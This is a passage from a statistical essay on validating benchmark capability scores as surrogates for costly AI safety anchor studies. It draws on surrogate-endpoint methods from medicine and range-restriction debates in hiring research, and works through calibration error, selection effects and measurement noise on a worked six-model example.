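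Each model has five such capabilities, and each capability has its own *w*. Principal components lack the error term, so they treat every quirk of a task's wording or format as part of ability. Kearns also converts task scores to log-odds after correcting for lucky guesses. In the resulting fit, three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation, so no single factor dominates. But a version without the size term, fitted to the same log-odds, gave almost the same split. The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which is a reason to convert scores before extracting components.

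Kearns then tested which estimates predict best by holding out each task in turn and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relation between those capabilities and the held-out task on the bottom 80% of its scores, then predicted the top 20%.

| Predictor | Mean squared error, bottom 80% | Mean squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
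| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

Benchmark scores clearly predict outcomes better than model size does. The advantage of the structured model over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. All three predictors do worse on the best-performing models, where safety claims depend on them.

The worked data set can't separate capability from general progress either. Its six capability scores are evenly spaced, so if the six models came out in order at regular intervals, their release dates would have exactly the same correlation with the anchor outcomes as their capability scores. So would anything else that rose steadily over the same period. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for a model that breaks the pattern, such as a small new model with a high score. If the curve has really captured the passage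 of time, its prediction for that model could be badly wrong.

### How medicine validates a surrogate

Drug trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is available sooner than the outcome patients care about. Cancer trials, for example, often use progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies, in place of overall survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a valid surrogate, including that it must capture the treatment's full effect on the true outcome. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial usually lacks the statistical power to verify this. In 2000 Marc Buyse and colleagues therefore proposed pooling many trials.

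Their approach distinguishes between patients and treatments. *Individual-level* surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. This can happen simply because some patients have a milder disease. *Trial-level* surrogacy means that treatments which improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more. To measure it, analysts treat each randomised trial as one data point and fit

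effect on true outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on surrogate

The trial-level *R*² is the share of variance that this line explains. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, statisticians first proposed a single joint model of both effects but came to prefer a two-stage version because the joint model was so hard to compute. The two-stage version estimates the two effects within each trial and then regresses one on the other. Fitting a calibration curve takes the same two stages, with an anchor study in place of each trial.

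Bodies that decide which treatments to pay for rank evidence for surrogate endpoints in three levels, as *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes. From weakest to strongest, these are biological plausibility, individual-level association and trial-level surrogacy. In AI, the equivalent of biological plausibility is the argument that capture-the-flag puzzles resemble the steps of a real attack.

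A calibration curve doesn't quite reach the top level of evidence, because the models in the anchor set differ in size, training data, developer and date as well as in score. A randomised trial compares similar patients with and without a treatment, so the difference in their outcomes is due to the treatment. The anchor set shows that models with higher scores have had worse safety outcomes, but not that an intervention which raises a model's score by two points would change its outcome by the amount on the curve.

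Comparing changes rather than levels comes closer to the medical test. In the worked data set, each model scores two points higher than the one before it, and the log-odds of the anchor outcome change by +0.45, +0.45, +0.90, −0.15 and +1.65 (mean 0.66, standard deviation 0.67). A two-point gain in score has therefore come with anything from a slight fall to a very large rise in the anchor outcome, although the levels have a correlation of 0.95. A more rigorous test would run the anchor study on the same model before and after an intervention such as fine-tuning on laboratory protocols, so that only the intervention differed.

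The medical literature also offers guidance on how many data points are enough. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten trials for assessing trial-level surrogacy. The researchers had only two, so they grouped the participating centres by region into 28 units with a median of 170 patients. This let them run the regression, but units from the same trial share a treatment protocol, so 28 units probably contain less information than 28 separate trials would.

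Even when a method for validating surrogates exists, researchers don't always use it. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found 47 studies that concluded progression-free survival is a valid surrogate. Only 24 reported a trial-level *R*² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument. Germany's institute for assessing health care publishes cut-offs for an acceptable *R*², but *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls them arbitrary. Developers who want to use benchmarks as surrogates have no cut-off that everyone accepts.

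### Predicting METR's time horizons from Epoch's scale

The nearest thing to a real calibration curve for frontier models uses METR's time horizons as the outcome. They are more costly to measure than a benchmark score, though far cheaper than a laboratory trial. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores with METR's horizons for the same models. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models and tested it on the remaining 40%:

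time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The line explained 85% of the variance in log horizons. It predicts a horizon of about four minutes for the original GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. An error of 0.1 in a capability score changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues fitted the line before METR re-estimated many of its horizons in January 2026, so the coefficients apply to the older values.

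Single benchmarks were less reliable predictors. Of the 38 benchmarks on the scale, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few for any analysis. The median *R*² for the other 18 was 0.62.

| Predictor of METR's time horizon | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Capability score from all benchmarks | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath alone | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) alone | 0.75 |
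| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified alone, LiveBench alone | below 0 |

A negative *R*² means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, because METR's tasks are software-heavy.

The capability score's *R*² of 0.85 is more trustworthy than FrontierMath's 0.97 because it is based on roughly 26 models. Only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. With the same 60/40 split, the FrontierMath relation would be fitted on six models and tested on four, and Ho and colleagues caution that very high correlations are easy to get from so few points. The rows are only roughly comparable, because each *R*² comes from a different set of models.

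Picking the best of many predictors raises the chance of a spurious correlation. Suppose an analyst with six anchor outcomes tries 18 benchmarks, all unrelated to the outcome. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a correlation above 0.81. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁸, or about 37%. An analyst should therefore choose the predictor before seeing the anchor outcomes, or at least disclose how many they tried.

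### A correlation of 0.95 from six models

The correlation in the worked data set is 0.95, which most readers would take as proof that the score works. A confidence interval for a correlation *r* uses the transformation

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

whose standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* points. Here *z* is 1.87 and the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.74 to 3.00, and converting the ends back gives correlations from 0.63 to 0.995. In terms of *R*², the true share of explained variance could be anything from 39% to 99%.

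With a correlation at the low end of the range, the capability score would be a mediocre guide to the anchor outcome. Even with one at the high end, a developer can't tell how far off the next prediction will be, because a correlation has no units. The developer needs the prediction error in log-odds or percentage points to compare it with the distance to the harm threshold.

### Predicting a model the curve has not seen

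The residual standard deviation of 0.40 is in the right units, but it is calculated from the same models used to fit the line. Each model pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. A *leave-one-out check* avoids this by dropping one model, refitting the line to the other five, predicting the dropped model's outcome, and repeating this for every model.

For a straight line there is a shortcut that avoids refitting:

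leave-one-out error = residual / (1 − leverage)

*Leverage* measures how much a model's own outcome affects the line's prediction for that model. In this data set it is 1/6 + *x*²/70 for a model with score *x*, so it is largest at the two ends of the score range. The strongest model has a leverage of 0.52, and its error grows from 0.45 to 0.95 when the line is fitted without it.

| Capability score | Actual outcome | Predicted from the other five | Error in log-odds |
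|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 9% | 7% | +0.32 |
| −3 | 13% | 13% | 0.00 |
| −1 | 19% | 22% | −0.18 |
| 1 | 37% | 32% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 33% | 54% | −0.85 |
| 5 | 72% | 50% | +0.95 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.55, compared with a residual scatter of 0.40. The largest error, which is also the most worrying for safety, is for the strongest model. The fit to the other five models predicts that it completes 50% of the steps, but it completed 72%.

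Refitting the line while leaving out one model at a time also shows how much a verdict depends on a single study. For the candidate at 7, the line fitted to all the models predicts 75%. Without the model at 5, the prediction falls to 62%, and without the model at 3 it rises to 82%, which is above the 80% harm threshold. The prediction for the candidate at 2 stays between 33% and 45% whichever model is left out. A developer could publish these ranges with very little extra work.

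Leave-one-out is still easier than the real task, because most dropped models have both weaker and stronger neighbours in the fit, while a candidate is usually stronger than every earlier model. Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by fitting to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. An analyst with six anchors can do the same by taking them in release order and predicting each later anchor from those before it.

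The first three anchor studies tested models with capability scores of −5, −3 and −1, and their results lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1. That line predicts 27% for the model with a capability score of 1, but the actual result was 37%. Refitted to four models, the line predicts 48% for the model at 3, and the result was 33%. Refitted to five, it predicts 50% for the strongest model, at 5, and the result was 72%. The original three-model line would have predicted 48% for that model. Across the three forecasts of the next model, the typical error is 0.70 in log-odds, nearly twice the residual scatter.

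Three forecasts are also too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and early fits to three or four points will do worse than a fit to six. But the candidate at 7 is only 0.29 below the threshold in log-odds, and all three forecasts missed by more than that.

### Several models from one developer

All the calculations so far treat the six models as independent evidence. But models from one developer share training data, methods and often a base model, so they tend to deviate from the curve in the same direction, as Claude models did in Ho and colleagues' benchmark predictions. If a developer's models are unusually good at a task such as operating a network, the results of all its anchor studies will probably lie above the calibration curve.

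The *effective number* of anchors is the number of independent ones that would give the same precision. If each developer contributes *m* of the *n* models, and the residuals of two models from the same developer have a correlation of ρ, then for the average height of the curve

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

| Where the six models come from | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
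| Six developers, one model each | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three developers, two models each | 6 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Two developers, three models each | 6 | 3 | 2.3 |
| One developer, six models | 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Six anchors are too few to estimate ρ usefully, so the analyst has to assume a value or show the result for several values. Two checkpoints of the same model, such as the two versions of Mythos Preview on AISI's network range, presumably have a ρ close to 1, so together they provide little more information than one anchor.

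The formula covers only the height of the curve. The effect on its slope depends on how each developer's models are spread along the capability scale. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and two developers made three models each. If one developer made the three weakest models and the other the three strongest, a difference between developers looks like an effect of capability, and the standard error of the curve at a score of 7 is 0.49, compared with 0.37 for independent models. If the two developers' models alternate along the scale, the standard error is 0.35, because an offset shared by one developer's models then hardly affects the slope. For the same number of studies, anchors that cover each developer's weak and strong models therefore give a more precise curve.

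Dependence also weakens the leave-one-out check, since a dropped model may be closely related to models that remain. Dropping all of a developer's models at once addresses this. Suppose developer A made the models at −5, −1 and 3, and developer B made those at −3, 1 and 5. Predicting each developer's models from the other's gives a typical error of 0.67, compared with 0.55 when one model is dropped at a time. Part of the increase comes from fitting a line to three points instead of five. For the candidate at 7, the line fitted to A's models predicts 54% and the line fitted to B's predicts 84%, so an inability claim might hold if A built the candidate and fail if B did.

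With more anchors, the analyst could give each developer its own offset from a common curve and estimate how much the offsets vary. Six outcomes are too few for that, so the analyst has to assume a value. If half of the residual variance comes from differences between developers, the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.28. For a candidate that scores 7 and comes from a developer with no anchor studies, an unfavorable offset of one standard deviation would remove nearly all of the 0.29 margin, even before counting the candidate's own scatter.

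## When the anchor studies cover only the strongest models

Anchor studies are expensive, so evaluators tend to save them for the models that worry them most, usually the newest and strongest. A developer may end up with three anchored models close together near the top of the capability scale and none below them. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. They have studied it for over a century, because universities have grades only for the students they admitted and employers have job performance data only for the people they hired.

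If only the models at 1, 3 and 5 in the worked data set had anchor studies, the fitted line would be

log-odds = −1.225 + 0.375 × score

| Quantity | All six models | Strongest three |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the capability scores | 3.74 | 2.00 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Slope | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 0.17 to 0.43 | −2.9 to 3.7 |
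| Residual standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Prediction for the candidate at 7 | 75% | 80.2% |

The slope has moved by less than a third of its new standard error, so the three models provide no evidence that the relation is different at the top, but they provide little information about it either way. A line through three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.78 to 12.7. The prediction for the candidate at 7 is now slightly above the 80% harm threshold.

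### A lower correlation from the same line

A correlation compares how far outcomes rise along the line with how much they scatter around it. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, then

*r*² = (slope × *s*)² / ((slope × *s*)² + scatter²)

With a slope of 0.3 and a scatter of 0.40, a spread in capability of 3.74 gives a correlation of 0.94. Narrowing the spread to 2 lowers the correlation to 0.83, and narrowing it to 1 lowers it to 0.60. In all three cases, an extra point of capability has the same effect and the typical prediction error is the same.

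The narrow spread also raises the slope's standard error, which is the scatter divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances from the average score. That sum falls from 70 to 8, which by itself would raise the standard error from 0.05 to 0.14. The rest of the increase to 0.26 comes from the larger estimate of scatter.

Automated quality metrics for audio have the same problem. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) grouped speech recordings by their human ratings and found that the metrics' correlation with those ratings changed markedly within a group. It also points out that nobody knows in advance whether a data set covers the range that matters in use.

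### The Thorndike correction

The usual repair is *Thorndike's Case II*, after the psychologist Robert Thorndike, although Karl Pearson introduced it in 1903. Quantargo's *range.correction*, a help page for the R statistics language, writes it as

*R* = (*r* × *S*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *S*²/*s*²)

Here *r* and *s* are the correlation and the standard deviation of the scores in the restricted group, *S* is the standard deviation in the full group, and *R* is the correlation the full group should have. For the strongest three models, *r* is 0.82, *s* is 2 and *S* is 3.74, so

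*R* = (0.82 × 1.87) / √(1 − 0.68 + 0.68 × 3.5) = 0.94

The true value for all six models is 0.95. Some of that agreement is luck, because the three-model line is too steep and its scatter too large, and these errors partly cancel.

The formula keeps the slope and scatter of the restricted group and substitutes the wider spread, so it is correct only if the relation is a straight line over the full range and the scatter is the same size everywhere. Neither assumption can be tested with three frontier models. A curve with one bend passes exactly through any three points, and fitting a line to them leaves only one degree of freedom, which can't show whether the scatter changes with capability. In the full data set, the typical residual is 0.44 for the three strongest models and 0.12 for the three weakest. This hints that the scatter does change, but six points are too few to rule out chance.

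Researchers rarely test these assumptions, according to *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of how the makers of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, reported its accuracy. The paper also accuses the test makers of preferring corrections that raise their correlations. Their report corrected for range restriction but not for *shrinkage*, the drop in fit when a line fitted to one set of data is applied to new data. For the three strongest models, the usual shrinkage formula cuts *r*² from 0.68 to 0.35. Using that smaller value in Thorndike's formula gives a correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.94.

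*S* is also hard to choose, because AI models have no obvious equivalent of an employer's pool of job applicants. If the analyst included small open models in the full group and *S* rose to 8, the same three anchor studies would yield a correlation of 0.985. Anyone can push the result towards 1 by widening the full group.

The corrected correlation is also of little use for an inability claim, because raising it from 0.82 to 0.94 changes neither the slope's standard error nor the scatter of 0.73.

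### Why a model got its study

So far the analyst has selected on the proxy by keeping the three models with the highest capability scores. The damage from range restriction depends on what the evaluators selected on. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated 5,000 people whose test scores and job performance had a correlation of 0.60, then kept the top half in three different ways. The correlations below come from their paper, and the slopes follow from the distributions they specify, with both measures scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

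| Who stays in the sample | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top half on the test | 0.398 | 0.60 |
| Top half on job performance | 0.412 | 0.28 |
| Top half on a third measure | 0.414 | 0.53 |

All three selections reduce the correlation by about the same amount, so an analyst can't tell from the correlation which one took place. The slopes, however, are very different. Selecting on the test leaves the slope unbiased, because the people who stay at each test score are typical of everyone with that score. Selecting on performance removes the poor performers at each score, and most of the people removed have low scores, so the fitted line starts too high and rises too slowly.

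The equivalent for AI is an anchor study that goes ahead because a model looked worrying. Suppose the six-model line is exactly right, the scatter is 0.40, and evaluators only study models that would complete at least 40% of the steps. A typical model with a score of 1 would complete 33% and not be studied, so any model studied at that score would be unusually capable for it. A model at 5 would nearly always qualify. On average, a line through studied models at 1, 3 and 5 would then have a slope of 0.17 instead of 0.30, and it would predict 69% for the candidate at 7 instead of 75%. The selection of studies alone would double the candidate's estimated margin below the harm threshold, from 0.29 to 0.57 in log-odds.

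Evaluators can't know a study's outcome before they run it, so they choose models by the outcomes they expect. If those expectations come only from the benchmark scores that also go into the capability score, this is still selection on the proxy and doesn't bias the slope. If they come from a pilot run of the exercise, or from an expert's alarm after a day with the model, the slope is biased to the extent that they contain information about the outcome that the score lacks.

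Selection can also happen after the study. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) gives the example of research that includes only students who went on to graduate. A developer selects its anchor set in the same way when it publishes its reassuring trials and keeps the alarming ones private.

The last row of the table is *indirect selection*, in which the choice depends on a third variable related to the proxy, the outcome or both. Evaluators who study each developer's flagship model select indirectly, because they choose by prominence rather than score. This doesn't change the slope if prominence is related to the outcome only through the capability score. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the third variable had a correlation of 0.90 with the test, but it predicted performance slightly better than that correlation alone would imply,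 so selecting on it lowered the slope a little.

Selection can also make the wrong benchmark look best. In another of their examples, one measure has a correlation of 0.50 with performance and a second has 0.45. After the employer hires the top 30% on the first measure, the correlations among those hired are 0.29 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Similarly, if an institute uses scores on one hacking benchmark to pick models for network exercises, that benchmark may well look like a poorer predictor among the anchored models than a rival that wasn't used to pick them.

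Astronomers have general methods for handling this problem because telescopes miss faint objects. Mantz (2019), in *Coping with Selection Effects*, sets out when an analyst can ignore selection. The condition that matters here is that selection must not depend on unobserved data. Choosing models by capability score meets this condition because the unstudied models also have scores, but choosing them by outcome does not. When selection can't be ignored, the analyst can include the selection rule in the statistical model, as the probability that an object with given measurements enters the data. Unlike astronomers, who don't know how many objects they missed, a developer can list every model it didn't study. It still needs to know the selection rule, so it should record, before seeing each study's result, why the study went ahead.

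### The argument over routine correction

Hiring researchers corrected for range restriction as a matter of course until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the practice had inflated the field's best-known results. (The journal printed the paper in 2022, and the replies use that date.)

Their argument depends on the difference between direct and indirect selection. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired falls to 0.60 of its value among all applicants, and observed correlations need a large correction. But most validation studies give the test to existing employees, whom the employer hired on some other basis. If that basis has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, which is about as high as they found between different hiring methods,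 hiring the top half on it only reduces the standard deviation to 0.92 of its value among all applicants, so the correction should be small.

Researchers pooling many studies had usually taken the correction from the few that reported it and applied it to all. Those few were often studies in which the test had decided who was hired. One European review covered 120 studies of cognitive ability tests but had restriction estimates from only 20. Correcting for restriction and for unreliable performance ratings raised its average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested existing employees. Across hiring methods, Sackett and colleagues reduced the accepted average correlations by 0.10 to 0.20. They recommend no correction when an analyst lacks sound information about the restriction, because they prefer a slight underestimate to a large overestimate.

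Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that a correlation of 0.90 between the hiring basis and the test is not implausible, and that employers often hire 30% of applicants or fewer. They concluded that range restriction in studies of existing employees is more severe than claimed. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists, but that such severe cases are uncommon. Elsewhere they cite an older review in which tests of cognitive ability correlated 0.34 with performance on average among existing employees, but only 0.26 where employers had used the test to hire. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that correcting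 the correlations for some hiring methods and not others makes the resulting ranking meaningless, and they recommend sensitivity analyses.

The choice of reference group has also caused errors. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, traced overcorrection to the use of national norms for *S* when recent applicants for a given job vary much less than the general workforce. They found that with the right norms, corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases.

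Sackett and colleagues' reason for expecting little range restriction doesn't apply well to AI. Benchmarks are much more closely related to one another than hiring methods are, so choosing flagship models probably narrows the range of scores on any benchmark considerably. Their warning about missing information applies fully, because few evaluators could say how the anchored models were chosen or what population they represent. Safety is another reason to leave the correlation uncorrected, since overcorrecting it would make a benchmark look like a more reliable basis for claiming that a model lacks a capability than anyone has shown it to be.

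### What to do with three strong anchors

The easiest improvement is to report the slope, its standard error and the residual scatter instead of the correlation. A slope of 0.375 with a standard error of 0.26 and residual scatter of 0.73, estimated from three models, would rightly look like weak evidence. A regulator could learn much the same from a scatterplot of the three points.

Anchoring a weaker, older model helps far more. Adding the model at −5 to the three strongest gives a slope of 0.29 with a standard error of 0.07, close to the 0.05 from all six models. The prediction for the candidate at 7 returns to 75%. The standard error shrinks as the scores spread out, so one distant point reduces it more than several nearby ones.

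Older, weaker models seldom succeed, so their outcomes are noisy. With ten attempts, a success rate of 9% has a standard error of about 1.1 in log-odds, enough to shift the slope by 0.12. The older model must also lie on the same line as its successors, with the same scatter. Thorndike's formula relies on the same assumption, but here there is at least one observation to check it against. Using an older model saves money only when the model acts alone, because the participants in a human trial cost the same whichever model they use.

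If the developer has withdrawn its older models, evaluators could test smaller ones from the current family, or weaken a strong model by removing tools, cutting its token budget or training it to forget part of what it knows. Weakening a model assumes that it would then do as well in the anchor study as an ordinary model with the same benchmark score, which may not be true. Suppose the evaluators make the strongest model forget facts covered by the benchmarks until its score falls to −3, but it keeps enough practical skill to complete 25% of the steps. The ordinary model at −3 completed 13%. Adding the weakened model to the three strong anchors gives a prediction of 70% for the candidate at 7, compared with 77% if the ordinary one is added. A method that lowers benchmark scores more than real performance therefore leads evaluators to underestimate the candidate, which is the dangerous kind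 of error. Cutting the token budget probably has the opposite effect, because it hurts performance more on a long exercise than on short benchmark tasks, so the fitted line would be too steep.

Several weakened versions of one model would also be closely related, so their results would scatter less than those of unrelated models, and a prediction for another developer's model would look more precise than it is. Evaluators can test whether weakened models are a fair substitute for ordinary ones by running the anchor study on one ordinary model with about the same benchmark score as a weakened one. If the two outcomes differ by much more than their standard errors, the weakened models shouldn't be used to fit the curve.

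## Correcting for noise in the capability scores

Every fit so far has treated the capability scores as exact. But the scores depend on which problems a benchmark contains, chance variation between runs and how the evaluator worded the prompt, so a second round of testing would give each model a somewhat different score. This random noise flattens the fitted line, whereas equal under-elicitation of every model does not. If the line is too flat, its predictions are too low for a candidate stronger than the anchored models.

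### How noise flattens the line

Statisticians call this effect *regression dilution*. Suppose that

log-odds = α + β × true score + scatter

measured score = true score + noise

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to both the true score and the scatter. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the measured scores with the log-odds, divided by the variance of the measured scores. Noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but adds its own variance to the denominator, so in a large sample

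fitted slope = β × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

The fraction that multiplies β is the *reliability*, the share of variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between models. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide for epidemiologists, notes that it equals the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated measurements of the same subject agree.

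The models with the highest measured scores tend to have had good luck in testing. Their anchor outcomes match their true scores, which are lower, so they pull the upper end of the fitted line down, while unlucky models at the bottom pull the lower end up.

Noise in the anchor outcome scatters the points more and increases the slope's standard error, but it does not bias the slope. A success rate measured from ten attempts at a network exercise may be too high or too low, but neither error is more likely for strong models than for weak ones.

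The measured scores in the worked data set have a variance of 14 (70 divided by 5). Suppose each carries noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, or a variance of 2.25. The true scores then have an estimated variance of 11.75, the reliability is 11.75/14 = 0.84, and the corrected slope is

0.30 / 0.84 = 0.36

The scores average zero, so the corrected line still has a height of −1 at a score of 0. For the candidate at 7, the prediction rises from 75% to 82% of steps (log-odds of 1.50), which is above the 80% harm threshold. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 would be enough to bring that prediction to the threshold. The prediction for the candidate at 2 rises only from 40% to 43%, because its score is close to the average.

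The same noise distorts the slope far more when the anchored models are close together. The three strongest models' scores have a variance of 4, so their reliability is only 0.44. Dividing their slope of 0.375 by that reliability gives 0.86, which raises the prediction for the candidate at 7 to 97%. The division also more than doubles the slope's standard error, which was already 0.26.

### When the uncorrected slope is the right one

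The candidate's measured score is noisy too. A model that scores 7, when the anchored models average 0, has probably had some luck, and its expected true score is

average + reliability × (measured score − average) = 0 + 0.84 × 7 = 5.9

Putting 5.9 into the corrected line gives 75%, the same as putting 7 into the uncorrected one, because the two adjustments cancel. If the candidate comes from the same population as the anchored models and its score is equally noisy, the uncorrected line already gives the right prediction, and correcting only the slope would make the prediction too high.

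The prediction therefore depends on which true scores were plausible for the candidate before anyone tested it. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) shows that even an analyst who knew the curve and the noise level perfectly could not predict an outcome from a noisy score without knowing the distribution of true scores.

| Assumption about the candidate measured at 7 | Expected true score | Predicted outcome |
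|---|---|---|
| Same population as the anchors, same noise | 5.9 | 75% |
| Same population, noise halved to 0.75 | 6.7 | 80.0% |
| Same population, no noise | 7.0 | 82% |
| Newer population averaging 5, same noise | 6.7 | 80.0% |
| Newer population averaging 7, same noise | 7.0 | 82% |

The "same population" assumption is hard to defend for a new flagship model. Developers improve their models over time, so there is little reason to expect the newest to resemble the average of its predecessors. If the six models in the worked data set were released in order of increasing score, each scored two points more than the last, and the trend predicts a score of 7 for the next one. A score of 7 would then not suggest luck, and the expected true score should stay at 7.

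Better measurement of the candidate also breaks the cancellation. A developer preparing a safety case might run many more benchmarks on the candidate than anyone ran on the older models. The candidate's score would then need less discounting, but the line would still be too flat because of the noise in the old scores. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in medicine, where researchers may fit a model to one kind of blood pressure reading and doctors then use another. In their simulations, such a mismatch could distort predictions so much that the model was no longer clinically useful. A follow-up, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022), proposes calculating the effect of an expected mismatch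 before anyone uses the model. The table above is a small version of that analysis.

### Measuring the reliability

The noise level of 1.5 was an assumption. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) describes how to estimate reliability by measuring some subjects twice and calculating the intraclass correlation or the slope of the second measurement on the first. Retesting the most extreme 20 to 30% of subjects often corrects the slope nearly as precisely as retesting everyone. For anchored models, that means repeating the benchmarks on the weakest and strongest models.

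Repeating the measurements on too few subjects makes the corrected estimate less precise. In Berglund's example, which relates insulin sensitivity to fasting insulin, the uncorrected slope is −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to −0.39. Retesting only 2% of subjects gives a corrected slope of −0.57 with a much wider interval, from −0.78 to −0.36.

The choice of second measurement matters more than the choice of correction formula. The easiest option is to run the same benchmark again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. Within a configuration, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was set to zero.

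This is a lot of noise for comparing two similar models, but very little on the capability scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.4, like the newer one in the linking example, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points near a score of 35% equals about 0.16 points of capability. An analyst who counted only this noise would calculate a reliability of 0.998 for the six scores and conclude that they needed no correction.

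The choice of problems adds more. For *N* problems with *R* runs each, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score as

(variance between problems + average variance between runs / *R*) / *N*

Repeating a benchmark reduces the noise from variation between runs of the same problem, but not the noise from the choice of problems. One study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The study recommends running each problem two or three times to measure both sources of noise, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst should resample whole problems, because pooling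 all the runs as if they were independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

On a benchmark with 100 problems and a slope of 0.4, the choice of problems adds noise to a score near 60%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 capability points. Some of this noise is common to all models, because a batch of unusually hard problems lowers every score, so the analyst should draw the same resampled problems for every model and refit the capability scale each time. Resampling whole benchmarks as well would capture the noise from the choice of benchmarks, which is probably larger.

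Prompts are another source of noise. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting styles as a sample from the many that people use, and calculates how reliability changes with the number of prompts averaged. The same approach works for capability scores if each model runs under several prompts. However, small prompt effects are hard to detect. With 99 problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues could not reliably detect any effect smaller than about 5 percentage points, roughly half a point of capability on the benchmark above.

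*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) combines such sources in one model, for benchmarks in which language models act as judges. It splits each score into parts due to the system, the problem, the judge, the run and their combinations. If one judge favours one system, averaging that out takes more judges, not more problems. The paper also points out that the variance between systems has one fewer degree of freedom than there are systems, so six models give only five. In the worked data set, the 95% interval for the variance of the population the models came from is about 5.5 to 84, so with noise of 1.5 the population's reliability could be anything from 0.59 to 0.97.

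An analyst can also calculate reliability from the standard errors that the scale-linking software reports. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for language-model judges and accepts a reliability above 0.7, following a convention in psychology. That threshold is far too low for a calibration curve. With a reliability of 0.7, the corrected slope would be 0.43 and the candidate at 7 would be at 88%.

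Some programs shrink uncertain scores towards the average before reporting them. These scores flatten the fitted line little or not at all, so dividing its slope by the reliability would correct for noise twice and make the slope too steep. Epoch's index uses flat priors for capabilities, so its scores are shrunk only slightly.

### Four methods and their inputs

The *reliability correction*, also called regression calibration, is the division used above. It needs the noise variance and the variance of the measured scores.

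*Deming regression* treats both axes as noisy, so it minimises a weighted sum of squared vertical and horizontal misses. The analyst supplies δ, the ratio of the error variance in the outcomes to the error variance in the scores. The slope is

(*s*ᵧ² − δ*s*ₓ² + √((*s*ᵧ² − δ*s*ₓ²)² + 4δ*c*²)) / 2*c*

where *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are the variances of the scores and the log-odds, and *c* is their covariance. In the worked data set these are 14, 1.386 and 4.2. If the outcomes have an error of 0.3 and the scores 1.5, δ is 0.04 and the slope is 0.32. The outcome error should include real differences between models that the score misses, because Deming regression otherwise blames them on the scores.

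*Simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX, measures the damage that noise does by adding more of it. The statisticians Cook and Stefanski introduced it in 1994. It works in four steps:

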